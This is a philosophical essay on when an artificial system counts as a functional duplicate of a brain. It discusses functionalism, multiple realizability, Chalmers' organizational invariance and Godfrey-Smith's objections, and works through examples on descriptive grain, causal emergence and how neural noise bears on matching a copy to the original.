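# When a copy of a brain counts as a functional duplicate: level of detail, noise, changing rules and metabolism

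## What is claimed when a brain is said to have a functional duplicate

A functional duplicate of a brain is a system whose parts interact in the same pattern as the parts of that brain, whatever they are made of. Philosophers usually discuss imaginary cases, such as a computer that simulates somebody's brain in every detail, or a skull in which electronic chips have gradually replaced the nerve cells. Many of them hold that such a duplicate would have the same thoughts and feelings as the original. That conclusion assumes that the copy does what the brain does, which is difficult to judge because a brain's responses vary from one occasion to the next, its cells change as they work, and the chemistry by which they signal overlaps with the chemistry that keeps them alive.

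### Functionalism and the example of pain

According to functionalism, the theory of mind behind these cases, a state is a pain, a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in the system that has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple theory of pain. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to stop, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. On this theory, any creature in an internal state with those causes and effects is in pain. That state could be the activity of certain nerve fibres in a human and an electronic state in an android.

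Functionalism has two older rivals. Behaviourists equated a mental state with a disposition to behave in certain ways, which has trouble explaining how people can hide every sign of pain or act as if in pain when they feel none. Identity theorists equated each type of mental state with a type of brain state, which seems to imply that a creature without a brain like ours could not have the same kinds of pain, however similar its behaviour and inner workings. Functionalists treat mental states as inner causes of behaviour but leave open what those states are made of.

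Early functionalists borrowed the idea of a machine table from computing. A machine table lists the next state and the output for every combination of a system's current state and input. For example, a locked coin-operated turnstile unlocks when it receives a coin. When it is unlocked and someone pushes, it lets them through and locks again. The table doesn't specify a material, so an attendant with a rope who follows the same rules satisfies it too. It describes a simple functional organization, which is the pattern of which states of a system's parts cause which later states and outputs, regardless of what the parts are made of.

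Hilary Putnam, the American philosopher most closely associated with this version of functionalism, let the entries in the table be probabilities. A worn turnstile that ignores one coin in fifty still has a table, with entries of 0.98 and 0.02, so a system can behave variably and still have a functional organization. *The nature of mental states* (1975, reprinted from a 1967 paper) also points out that one physical system can satisfy many tables at once, so it defines the system's functional organization only relative to a description. The attendant and the turnstile share the table above, but not a table that also includes how many milliseconds the unlocking takes. A description's grain is the level of detail at which it distinguishes parts, states and times, and a functional duplicate is always a duplicate at some stated grain.

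### Multiple realizability

Putnam's paper is also the source of the best-known argument for multiple realizability, the claim that systems with very different physical make-up can have the same kind of mental state. He was arguing against the identity theory, which holds that every psychological state is a physical-chemical state of the brain. If pain is such a state, he argued, then every creature that can feel pain, whether reptile, octopus or extraterrestrial, must be capable of that state, and no physically possible creature that cannot feel pain can be capable of it. He conceded that evolution might have produced the same state repeatedly, as it produced nearly identical eyes in octopuses and mammals from different kinds of cells. But the theory covers every psychological state, so a single counterexample would refute it. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that one could be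 found, and suggested hunger, which a mammal and an octopus can share while the physical state behind it differs. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the similar example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees.

Multiple realizability became a reason to accept functionalism, though not a proof of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Ned Block and Jerry Fodor observed in 1972 that ordinary functional kinds such as mousetraps also come in many physical forms. If pains are like mousetraps in this respect, it seems right to describe them by their causes and effects.

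We can't infer from the animal examples, however, whether another material could carry the organization of one particular human brain in detail. Putnam himself wrote that different species share the transitions between states such as hunger and thirst only within wide and ill-defined limits. A hungry octopus and a hungry human share a rough pattern of seeking food and then stopping. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale raised a related difficulty in 1999, which the philosopher Rosa Cao summarises in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). If we describe brains as loosely as we usually describe pains, an octopus brain and a human brain have about as much in common as octopus pain and human pain do, and if we describe everything in fine detail, the pains differ as well as the brains.

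A much-discussed experiment on ferrets raises the same kind of doubt within one species. Researchers redirected the animals' optic nerves to the auditory cortex, and the ferrets could still see to some extent, so two different pieces of brain seemed to support the same capacity. Sceptics reply, as Polger reports, that the capacity was not quite the same, because the rewired ferrets saw much worse than normal ones. They add that the tissue was less different than it first appeared, because the rewired ferrets' auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex.

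### Neurons, spikes and synapses

When philosophers talk about duplicating a brain, the parts they have in mind are usually neurons, which are cells specialised for signalling. A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane by holding charged atoms, or ions, in different concentrations inside and outside. When enough channels in the membrane open and ions flow through, the voltage swings sharply for about a millisecond, and the swing travels along the cell's long fibre, the axon. This pulse is called a spike, or action potential.

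The axon ends close to other cells, and the junction between one neuron and the next is a synapse. At most synapses in the human brain, the signal crosses chemically. The arriving spike triggers transmitter release, in which the axon's ending lets out neurotransmitter molecules. These cross the narrow gap, attach to receptors on the receiving cell and make that cell more or less likely to produce its own spike. Activity can also cause lasting changes, such as strengthening a synapse, and neuroscientists call this capacity plasticity.

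Anyone copying a brain part by part has to decide what the parts are, and the whole neuron may not be the right unit. Cao notes that a single dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals, can spike and release transmitter locally while rarely affecting the rest of the cell. Neurons also do more than add up their inputs and then fire or stay silent. Some connect directly through gap junctions, small channels that let ions and molecules pass from cell to cell, and some transmitters spread slowly through the surrounding fluid. Glial cells, which are not neurons, help to regulate synapses.

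### Organizational invariance

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the functionalist idea a precise form for conscious experience, first in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) and then in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). In his account, a functional organization consists of a number of parts, the possible states of each part, and the rules by which the parts' states depend on inputs and earlier states, and outputs depend on the parts' states. His principle of organizational invariance is that if a system has conscious experiences, any other system with the same functional organization at a fine enough grain has qualitatively identical experiences.

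A description is "fine enough" if it is detailed enough to determine what the system is able and disposed to do. Describing a brain as two hemispheres that influence each other is too coarse, because a very simple device might fit that description and behave nothing like a person. Chalmers usually works at the level of neurons but allows that a lower level might be necessary. He also requires the two systems to be in corresponding states when they are compared, since otherwise a sleeping twin would count as a duplicate of someone awake.

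Chalmers presents the principle as a law of nature. He accepts that one can conceive without contradiction of a duplicate that feels nothing, just as one can conceive of a plate that flies upward when released, but he denies that the actual world works like that. This separates him from functionalists who identify pain with the state that plays the pain role. The difference matters little for judging duplicates, because he and they both infer the same experience from the same organization. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2011), he makes the broader claim that mentality in general, not only conscious experience, depends on organization in this way.

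Chalmers argues for the principle with a thought experiment in which chips replace a person's neurons one by one. Each chip responds exactly as the neuron did, so the person goes on talking and acting as before. If experience faded along the way, a perfectly rational person would be badly mistaken about their own experience and unable to notice. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than that the experience stays the same.

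### Sufficiency and achievability

The conclusion that a silicon system could share a person's mind requires two claims. Sufficiency is the claim that the same causal structure brings the same mental states, and achievability is the claim that a system made of another material can have that structure. Organizational invariance alone does not establish both. Discussions of machine minds often fail to separate these claims, because in the imaginary operation of replacing neurons with chips, the chips are assumed to do exactly what neurons do.

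Cao separates the question of whether functional duplicates share mental states from the question of which materials could make up a duplicate. She argues at length that few materials, and perhaps only biological ones, could have the functional organization of a brain. In a note on the neuron-replacement story, she states that her argument is compatible with organizational invariance, since invariance implies only that the same organization entails the same mental state and leaves open which physical systems can have that organization. One can therefore accept everything Chalmers claims about duplicates and still expect that no silicon duplicate will ever exist. Cao illustrates the point with colour. The brain's greyish pink is not one of its functional properties, but plausibly no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. If so, a green functional duplicate is impossible even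 though colour itself is irrelevant.

Chalmers likewise writes that if silicon could not reproduce the function of neurons, there would be no silicon duplicates to assess and the principle would be unaffected. Mogensen (2024) explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is a conditional, so it could be true even in a world whose laws allow only systems made of neurons, glia and similar tissue to be conscious. Cao rejects the objection that functionalism without multiple realizability is not really functionalism, arguing that a functionalist and an identity theorist could agree on exactly which creatures have minds and still disagree about why.

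Block imagined the population of China organized so that each person does the work of one neuron, with radio links in place of synapses. He stipulated that this system has the brain's functional organization, but doubted that the system as a whole would feel anything. The example is therefore an objection to the claim that functional organization is sufficient for experience. Chalmers answers that it is equally surprising that a lump of grey matter produces experience, and yet it does. His reply weakens the appeal to intuition but doesn't show that the population would be conscious.

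A functional duplicate might be called "achievable" because technology could produce it or because the laws of nature permit it. Chalmers relies only on the second sense, and grants that replacing neurons may be beyond any technology. Cao doubts that the laws of nature permit it, and in particular that chemistry allows any alternative to the materials brains already use, so better engineering could not remove her objection.

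The level of detail in the description affects both claims, in opposite directions. A coarse description is easy to satisfy in another material, but it gives little assurance of the same mental states because very dissimilar systems also fit it. A finer description gives more assurance, and at the extreme a molecule-for-molecule copy of a conscious person would presumably be conscious, but fewer materials could satisfy it. A defender of silicon duplicates needs one level of detail at which both claims hold.

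### The dispute and the questions it raises

The exchange between Chalmers and Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, is mainly about whether a functional duplicate is achievable. In 1996 Chalmers considered the objection that a digital machine could never follow the brain's continuous processes exactly. He replied that biological noise, the variation in a response that the input and the recorded state do not determine, makes such exactness unnecessary, and that in duplicating our cognitive capacities "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". He brought up this passage in October 2023, when Godfrey-Smith gave an online talk to a programme at New York University, and Godfrey-Smith's reply is in a footnote to the text of the talk, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023). Godfrey-Smith accepts that noise is an important feature of living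 systems. But he argues that neurons' normal activity also changes what they do, so the rules they follow keep changing and the effects build up over time. Comparing single operations, each consisting of one input and the response to it from a given starting state, misses this. He counts this cumulative change as a further functional difference between living and artificial systems, and he doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense, since functional similarity comes in degrees. He concludes only that the usual arguments fail to establish that a computer could reproduce what matters in a brain, not that it never could. The two positions do not directly conflict, because Chalmers' sentence is about capacities, the range of things a system can do, while Godfrey-Smith is comparing what actually happens in two systems over time.

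Anyone who judges a proposed duplicate has to take a position on these matters, and the order is not arbitrary. Nobody can say how much variation to tolerate, for example, before deciding which differences count at all. The questions are:

1. At what level of detail should the comparison distinguish parts, states and times?
2. How far may the copy's response to a single input depart from the brain's, given that the brain's own response might have been different?
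3. How noisy are neurons in fact, and does the noise contribute anything to the way the brain works?
4. Do the rules that take the system from one state to the next stay fixed while it runs, and if they change, does the copy change in the same way?
5. Does metabolism, the chemistry by which cells take in energy and maintain themselves, merely power the brain's signalling, or does it form part of the organization that a copy must have?
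6. Does a match in single operations still hold over a long history, in which each response alters the system that produces the next one?
7. Which machines, existing or possible, could meet the standard that these answers set?
8. Where a difference remains, does it make any difference to the mind?

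## Choosing the level of detail at which two systems are compared

To judge whether an artificial system does what a brain does, one must first decide how finely to describe both. Chalmers gives a format for describing a system's organization at any level of detail, and a condition for when that level is fine enough. Godfrey-Smith accepts that systems have functional organizations but thinks the condition fails to single out a level of detail.

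### Parts, states and rules

A machine table describes the state of a whole system with a single label, such as "locked". A brain has billions of parts in different states at once, and a single label leaves out those differences. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers replaces the label with a list with one entry for each part, and calls the result a combinatorial-state automaton. Each part i has its own rule fᵢ, which gives its next state, fᵢ(S₁, ..., Sₙ, I), from the present states S₁ to Sₙ of all the parts and the current input I. Similar rules give the outputs.

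A very small automaton might have two parts, A and B, each either on or off. At each step, A takes the value of the input, and B turns on if A was on and B was off, and otherwise turns off. When a single pulse arrives, A comes on at the next step, B comes on one step later as A goes off, and then both are off. A physical system has this organization if it divides into two corresponding parts, in separate regions of space, whose physical states can be sorted into "on" and "off" so that these rules hold causally. The rules must hold even for combinations of state and input that never occur, so that if the system were in any of the automaton's states and received any of its inputs, it would have to go into the right next state.

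This last requirement answers an argument Putnam published in 1988, after he had turned against functionalism. A rock passes through a series of physical states, and Putnam argued that someone could group these afterwards to match the states of any simple automaton without inputs. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that a match on one occasion is not enough, because the rock would have done something else if its surroundings had been slightly different.

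The comparison also has to divide each system into parts. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives with one that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. Suppose the first machine also keeps a record of its inputs and has a dial with spare settings. Someone could then group its overall states so that they satisfied the second machine's state-transition table, even though the first machine never does any arithmetic. It is much harder for a system to satisfy the description of an automaton with many interacting parts by accident. If the automaton has 1,000 parts with ten states each, it has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and the system has to respond correctly from every one.

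The format can also include probabilities, continuous quantities and continuous time, so noise and smoothly varying voltages don't by themselves exclude neurons. But it doesn't settle which level of detail to use. Like Putnam, Chalmers accepts that a system has many organizations at once. He thinks that which organization we ask about depends partly on our interests, but that whether a brain has that organization is an objective question.

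Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, calls a scheme for dividing a system into parts and states a "carving", and notes that carvings can be strange. One example from philosophy is the "incar", an object that exists only while a car is inside a garage. When the car leaves, the incar ceases to exist and an "outcar" appears. Chalmers doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule out such carvings, although most people would dismiss this one as unnatural.

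### When a coarse description has rules of its own

Some coarse descriptions fail for a simpler reason, which is that the groups they use don't behave in any regular way. For an example of a group that does, suppose a system has three states, a, b and c, and a coarser description groups a and b together as X and renames c as Y. If a and b each lead to Y with probability 0.2, then a system in X moves to Y with probability 0.2, regardless of whether it was in a or b.

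Now suppose that a leads to Y with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.9, and that a system that doesn't move to Y stays in the state it was in. What a system in X will do then depends on a detail that the coarse description leaves out. If the two states are equally likely at first, the chance of moving to Y is 0.5. After one step, nine in ten of the systems still in X are in a, because most of those in b have left, so the chance of moving to Y at the next step is only 0.18. An observer who could distinguish only X from Y would think that the rule had changed, although the underlying probabilities were constant. An apparent change in a neuron's rules may therefore only mean that the description omits something.

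Mathematicians call a grouping lumpable if, for any two groups, every state in the first has the same total probability of leading into the second. Chalmers' definition similarly requires every specific physical condition that counts as a given state to lead to the right next state. A grouping like the second one therefore gives a set of labels but not an organization with a rule for X.

A description of neurons as "firing" or "silent" probably fails in this way. A neuron that fired a millisecond ago cannot yet fire again, while another may be just below the voltage at which it would fire. Both are silent, but the same input affects them differently. Adding the membrane voltage would separate some of these cases, and adding the condition of the ion channels would separate more. How much detail is needed for the rules to become regular is an empirical question.

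The existence of regular rules isn't enough to determine which level of detail to use. A complete physical description has regular rules, and several coarser descriptions might too. Even the coarsest description, which puts every state of the brain into one group, has a regular rule, since the brain always stays in that group. But this description fits every system equally well, so it is useless for comparing brains with anything else.

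### The grain of behaviour

Chalmers requires a level of detail fine enough to determine what a system is able and disposed to do. This excludes such trivial descriptions, but it only sets a minimum, and more than one level can meet it.

Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, objects that behavioural dispositions, too, can be described at different levels of detail. Two systems may both be disposed to reach for a cup when thirsty, yet differ in how long the reach takes or how much it varies. They then have the same disposition under a coarse description but not under a finer one. So we have to decide how finely to describe a brain's behaviour before we can say how finely a copy must match the brain to fix that behaviour.

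In his 2023 talk, Godfrey-Smith uses timing to support his claim that functional similarity comes in degrees. A process might take a millisecond longer in the copy, or two parallel processes might be slightly less well synchronized. He thinks the question of how closely the timing must match in a "perfect" duplicate is ill-posed. Chalmers wrote in his book *Reality+* that a simulation would include any physical process that makes a difference to how the brain functions. Godfrey-Smith replies that an extra millisecond is a difference, although a tiny one, and that if the process is the basis of an experience, the experience differs slightly as well.

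Timing is easy to overlook because the usual formats leave it out. A combinatorial-state automaton that runs in discrete steps specifies the order of events but not how long each step takes, so a copy of a brain that ran a thousand times too slowly could satisfy the same description. The behavioural condition would exclude this copy if the list of capacities included catching a ball, but it doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable.

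The same delay can also matter greatly in one place and hardly at all in another. People locate sounds partly by the difference in when a sound reaches each ear. This difference is never much more than about 0.7 milliseconds, and a good listener can detect a difference of around a hundredth of a millisecond. A copy would misjudge where sounds came from if signals from one ear ran a millisecond late, but if signals from both ears ran a millisecond late, it would locate sounds normally and respond a millisecond later, which hardly anyone would notice. A single timing tolerance for the whole brain would therefore be too strict for some circuits and too lax for others.

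Coarse descriptions can still be true. Godfrey-Smith accepts that a robot can really learn or perceive, in a broad sense of those words, even if it does so very differently from a person. He also notes that experience has both coarse features, such as being in pain, and fine ones, such as being in a particular kind of pain. He disagrees with Chalmers about whether the finer functional features are just a brain's way of carrying out the coarse pattern or matter to the mind in their own right. He thinks some of them do matter, and that philosophers have become used to treating rather coarse patterns as the only relevant ones.

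Chalmers can answer the narrower complaint by specifying a level of detail. For example, it is definite to claim that two systems have the same organization when timing is measured to the nearest tenth of a millisecond. But if Godfrey-Smith is right, Chalmers can't rely on behaviour to determine which level to choose.

A defender of duplicates could try to choose the simplest organization that still produces the behaviour, and treat everything finer as a detail of construction. In his paper on rocks, Chalmers considers a similar principle for automata that have no separate parts. Suppose a system satisfies two such descriptions, each sufficient for its behaviour, and anything that satisfies the more complex one also satisfies the simpler one. According to the principle, the system has its mental properties because of the simpler one. However, any two of these automata with the same relation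 between inputs and outputs provably reduce to a common simplest automaton. Systems that behaved alike would then have the same mental properties however differently they worked inside, and functionalism would become behaviourism. Chalmers concludes that functionalists who want to avoid this must give up either the principle or the use of automata without parts. He adopts automata with parts, for which inner structure counts. But someone who then discards every inner detail that behaviour doesn't require risks discarding that structure too.

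### Matching the grain of mind and brain

A comparison can also go wrong if it describes minds at one level of detail and brains at another, as in the example of octopus and human pain. Bechtel and Mundale made the same criticism of Putnam's example of hunger in a 1997 conference paper, *Multiple Realizability Revisited*. They argued that humans and octopuses both seek food, but look for different foods in different ways and under different conditions, so their hunger is the same only when described coarsely. Their longer article, *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999), attributes the initial plausibility of multiple realizability to the same mismatch and to a failure to consider why people classify mental states and brain states.

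Their evidence that brains can also be grouped coarsely comes from how neuroscientists map them. Korbinian Brodmann, whose 1909 map divided the human brain into 47 areas, compared 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Later researchers studied vision in macaque monkeys on the assumption that much of what they found would hold for people. The maps also differ in their level of detail. In 1991, Daniel Felleman and David van Essen distinguished 32 areas in a region of the macaque brain that covers mainly three of Brodmann's areas.

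Several philosophers reject the argument from brain maps. In *Neuroscience and multiple realization*, Aizawa (2009) disputes that brain-mapping studies undermine multiple realization. *Testing Multiple Realizability* objects that Bechtel and Mundale looked at the wrong traits. Brain areas that correspond across mammals are homologous, meaning inherited from a common ancestor, so it is no surprise that they do similar work in similar ways. The relevant evidence would come from traits that resemble each other but evolved separately, such as the eyes of octopuses and mammals.

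Bechtel and Mundale write that when different brain activity seems to go with the same mental state, the usual reason is that the mental state has not been analysed finely enough. A blog discussion, *What is "the grain problem"?*, raises the suspicion that they want to use grain to guarantee a unique brain state for every psychological property. If the rule of equal grain always lets a researcher refine the mental description until it matches the neural one, no observation could count as a case of multiple realization. The rule also lacks a common unit for mental and neural descriptions. Bechtel and Mundale observe that a belief that it will rain might be described broadly, by a tendency to avoid getting wet, or narrowly, by a tendency to look for an umbrella. Nobody can tell from this whether the neural equivalent of the narrow description concerns brain areas, neurons or synapses.

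Their advice is still useful as a rule of consistency for judging duplicates. Someone who claims only that a copy would feel pain can reasonably compare it with a brain at a coarse level of detail, provided that the coarse pattern is what makes a state a pain. Claiming that the copy would have exactly the headache that a particular person has now requires a much closer match, so evidence for the first claim is often weak evidence for the second.

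### Selecting a grain by calculation

Some researchers have tried to calculate the right grain from a system's own pattern of causes and effects. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, used a measure called effective information. The procedure is to set a system to each of its possible states equally often and to measure, in bits, how much its next state reveals about the state to which it was set. A system scores well if each state has a predictable effect and different states have different effects. If the system has n states, pᵢⱼ is the probability of going from state i to state j, and qⱼ is the average probability of arriving at j over all the starting states, the formula is:

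EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / qⱼ)

Consider a system with four states. Each of the first three leads to any of those three with probability 1/3, and the fourth always leads to itself. If all four starting states are equally likely, each state has a probability of 1/4 of being the next state. Knowing that the system started in one of the first three raises the probability of each possible successor from 1/4 to 1/3, which gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, of information about the next state. Knowing that it started in the fourth raises the probability of its successor from 1/4 to 1, which gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average over the four starting states is (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4, or about 0.81 bits.

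If the first three states are grouped as one, the system has two states, each of which always leads to itself, and the effective information is exactly 1 bit. The coarser description scores higher because it leaves out the random movement within the group. Hoel and his colleagues concluded that a coarse description can capture more about causes than a fine one does, and called this causal emergence. If they are right, there is a principled reason to stop at a coarse level of detail, since finer detail would only add noise.

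The result depends heavily on how often the procedure uses each starting state. At the fine grain, the system starts in one of the first three states three-quarters of the time, but at the coarse grain it starts in the corresponding group only half of the time. If the coarse calculation keeps the original proportions of three-quarters and one-quarter, the score falls to 0.81 bits, the same as at the fine grain. If the fine calculation starts in the fourth state half of the time, it too gives 1 bit. The whole advantage of the coarse description in this example therefore comes from the change in proportions. The example shows that a grouping can lose nothing, which is a weaker finding than that the grouping gains something.

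Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee (2022) made a general criticism of this kind in *Causal Emergence: When Distortions in a Map Obscure the Territory*. They blamed the measure's use of averages and its equal weighting of starting states, which has nothing to do with how the system behaves. They also objected that setting a system to a coarse state can be ambiguous. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, putting the system into X could mean putting it into a or b, which have very different effects. Averaging those effects produces a number for X without establishing a rule that X follows.

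Hoel has since revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), which treats the scales of a system as slices of a single larger object and calculates what each scale adds to the system's causal workings. In *Engineering Emergence* (2025), Abel Jansma and Hoel extended this from one path through the scales to all possible groupings, and found that the contributions can lie mostly near the coarsest scales, mostly near the finest, or at many levels. This seems a more realistic picture of a complicated system, but it gives less help in choosing a level of detail. If several levels of a brain contribute, a duplicate has to match all of them unless someone can explain why a particular level is enough.

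No one could do the full calculation for a brain. Just 300 neurons, each described as on or off, have 2³⁰⁰ possible overall states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Researchers therefore have to work with small models or approximations, and they usually choose the level of detail when they build the model, before the calculation begins.

Integrated information theory, which Tononi originated, goes further by making the choice of grain part of a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, a system is conscious if its parts jointly constrain its past and future states in a way that the parts taken separately don't. Integrated information is the amount by which they do so. In principle, one calculates it for every candidate set of parts, for finer and coarser ways of grouping those parts into units, and for shorter and longer time steps. Among overlapping candidates,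 only the one with the highest value is conscious, and the units and time step that give that value are the grain of its experience. In a human brain, the units might be single neurons or groups of neurons, and the time step might be milliseconds or much longer.

Shiller cites the theory as a rare example of a view with a "canonical" carving, unlike a liberal view, which accepts any carving that satisfies the description. Two people who apply the theory's rule correctly must arrive at the same grain. But the reason for choosing the maximum comes from the theory's own account of experience, which holds that each experience is definite and has only one grain. Someone who rejects that account has no independent reason to use the rule. The theory also differs from Chalmers' view on duplicates. Shiller reports that its main proponents predict that a perfect simulation of a human brain on an ordinary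 processor would not be conscious, while certain arrangements of logic gates that do nothing intelligent would be.

### Differences that are relevant to the mind

An obvious reply to the example of the millisecond is that only differences relevant to the mind should count, which is sensible, but people disagree about which differences those are. The comparison is easier with novels because everyone already knows that the words matter and the typeface usually doesn't, so a copy in a different typeface can still be recognized as the same novel.

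If the relevant differences are defined as those that would change a mental state, the reply is circular, because two systems alike in every relevant respect would then have the same mental states by definition. A philosopher who thought that consciousness required carbon could agree and count carbon as relevant. Counting only functional differences would exclude carbon as such, but nobody could use that definition to assess a copy without first knowing which functional differences affect its mind.

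Two systems can be compared by their behaviour without mentioning the mind, but we still have to decide how finely to describe what they do. Godfrey-Smith also does not accept that any system with the same behaviour as a human must have the same mental states. He thinks that many internal differences are responsible for differences in experience, and that differences in behaviour are consequences of those same internal differences. A detail could therefore matter to experience even if no ordinary test of behaviour revealed it.

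Psychological theories offer a better way to avoid this circularity, because people can test them on other grounds. In global workspace theory, as Shiller describes it, the brain contains many specialised systems, and a conscious experience is information held in a central store and broadcast to all of them. If the theory is correct and complete, a difference inside one specialised system that changes nothing in the store or the broadcast is irrelevant to consciousness. This judgement is only as secure as the theory. Shiller notes that human experience could involve such a workspace even if a workspace were not sufficient for experience. The evidence comes from people, in whom the broad architecture and the fine detail of neurons always occur together, so it can't easily show that the architecture alone would be enough.

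Experiments can test whether some details matter. For example, a researcher can delay the sound to one ear by a fraction of a millisecond and ask the listener whether its position seems to change. If it does, that delay is relevant to hearing. A negative result is less certain, because the listener may fail to notice or report a small change, and because many changes that are too small to notice individually could have a large effect together. Each experiment tests a particular detail within a particular range, so its result doesn't establish a single level of detail for the whole brain.

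A defender of silicon minds may not need to choose a single level of detail, or even to require an exact duplicate. For many purposes, it would be enough if systems with closely similar organizations had closely similar minds. Godfrey-Smith objects that the usual candidates, devices made of ordinary computer materials, may not come close enough to a human's functional profile for this argument to support any conclusion about their experience. The weaker claim also assumes that the mind changes gradually as the organization does, so that a slight functional difference never separates a conscious system from an unconscious one. If so, the dispute is over how large the differences between a brain and its copy would be. Whether a timing difference of a millisecond is large, for example, depends on how much the brain's own timing varies.

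## Allowing for noise when matching one operation

A digital computer stores each quantity with a limited number of digits, so a digital copy of a brain must round off every voltage and concentration it represents. The rounding errors can be very small, but some systems amplify small differences into large ones. Chalmers used his argument about noise to conclude that these errors don't prevent a copy from having the brain's abilities. Whether the argument works depends on what a copy of a noisy system has to match, since such a system can respond to the same input in several ways.

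### The continuity objection

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) discussed an early version of the objection. The nervous system varies continuously, and a small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse the neuron sends out. A digital machine, which moves between separate states, might therefore seem unable to mimic it. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing illustrated how small differences grow by suggesting that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Mathematicians call systems with this kind of sensitivity chaotic.

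Turing replied in terms of his imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to distinguish a machine from a person by their typed answers. He compared a digital computer with a differential analyser, which calculated with continuous quantities. The computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would answer, but it could give the right sort of answer. If the interrogator asked for the value of π, for example, the computer could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. This is enough for the imitation game, but it does not show whether the parts inside the two machines do the same things.

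### Chalmers' reply

In the version that Chalmers considered in 1996, the worry is that our cognitive abilities might depend on the brain's continuity. A copy whose neurons had only a finite number of states would then lose something essential. His reply has four steps:

1. Biological systems contain background noise, so no process in them can depend on more than a certain amount of precision. He suggests a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ on an appropriate scale, purely as an illustration.
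2. A copy that represents the system's state to that precision, or to 10⁻²⁰ to be safe, does as well as the system itself can reliably do.
3. Because small differences can grow, the copy may behave differently from the system on a particular occasion. But it will behave as the system might have behaved if the noise had been slightly different.
4. The copy therefore has the same behavioural capacities as the system, even though its specific behaviour may differ.

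In an earlier version of the argument, from 1993, Chalmers concludes that a digital simulation will produce plausible behaviour, and that this is "all that a proponent of artificial intelligence need claim".

The first step is consistent with tiny differences having effects. In a chaotic system, a difference in the fifteenth decimal place could grow and change what happens. But noise in the tenth place constantly introduces much larger differences, so the system can't use the fifteenth place to carry information reliably. An animal's reliable capacities therefore can't depend on that place either.

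The limit is only approximate, because a brain can average over many noisy parts. The random error in an average of n independent readings shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If 10,000 neurons each signal a quantity with an independent error of 10%, their average has an error of about 0.1%, so a process might depend on more precision than any single neuron has. The safety margin in the second step more than covers this, since recovering a signal of size 10⁻²⁰ from noise of size 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 10²⁰ independent readings.

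Chalmers accepts that unlimited precision would make a difference. He imagines a quantity whose binary digits record, for every computer program, whether that program eventually stops. No digital computer can work this out for all programs, so a system that could read every digit could do something no digital computer can. A brain couldn't read them all, because noise would corrupt all but the first few.

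Mathematical results support him on this point. In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) considered systems whose long-run statistics no computer can calculate, and proved that, for a broad class of systems, adding a small amount of random noise makes those statistics computable. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) gives a similar result even for systems with infinitely many dimensions. *Cognition and the power of continuous dynamical systems* argues that noise reduces continuous neural networks to the power of traditional computing machines, and that biological information processing is full of noise. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), continuous networks with common kinds of noise can't even recognize every pattern that a simple finite-state machine can.

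These results make it hard to believe that continuity gives brains abilities that no digital machine could have. But they don't show that a particular rounded copy has the abilities of a particular brain. To conclude that, we would have to infer that the copy has the brain's capacities from the fact that it behaves as the brain might have behaved.

### Three standards of match

When a copy and a noisy original start in corresponding states and receive the same input, the copy could match the original in three ways. Under a same-output standard, it must do exactly what the original does on that occasion. Under a noise-band standard, it must do something the original might have done. Under a same-probabilities standard, it must produce each possible output with the same probability as the original.

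Suppose that each spike reaching a synapse has an independent 30% chance of triggering transmitter release. In real synapses, recent activity changes the odds. A copy that never releases transmitter would stay within the noise band every time, because silence is a possible response to any one spike. But the original has only about a 2.8% chance (0.7¹⁰) of staying silent for ten spikes in a row, while the copy is always silent. The copy also can't transmit a signal, which is the main thing a synapse does, so a copy can stay within the noise band without having the same capacities as the original.

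Another copy might release on the third, sixth and ninth of every ten spikes. Its overall frequency is exactly 30%, but it never releases on two successive spikes, which the original does 9% of the time. An observer could also predict its releases perfectly after watching a few cycles. Matching probabilities therefore means matching the probability of release at each spike, given the recorded state and what has just happened, not just the long-run frequency.

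A copy that releases with a probability of 0.3, drawing a fresh random number for each spike, meets the same-probabilities standard. Both it and the original release on 9% of spikes (0.3 × 0.3), and neither releases on 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they match on only 58%. The copy that never releases matches the original on 70% of spikes. If we judged copies by how often their outputs matched the original's, we would prefer the useless synapse to the good one. The original would also match itself on only 58% of spikes if someone could return it to the same recorded state and run it again.

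The noise-band standard also has a problem when outputs vary continuously. If the noise follows a bell curve, every output is possible, so the band includes everything. Restricting the band to the central 95% of outputs would exclude one in twenty of the original's own outputs, and a copy that always stayed inside the band would be less variable than the original.

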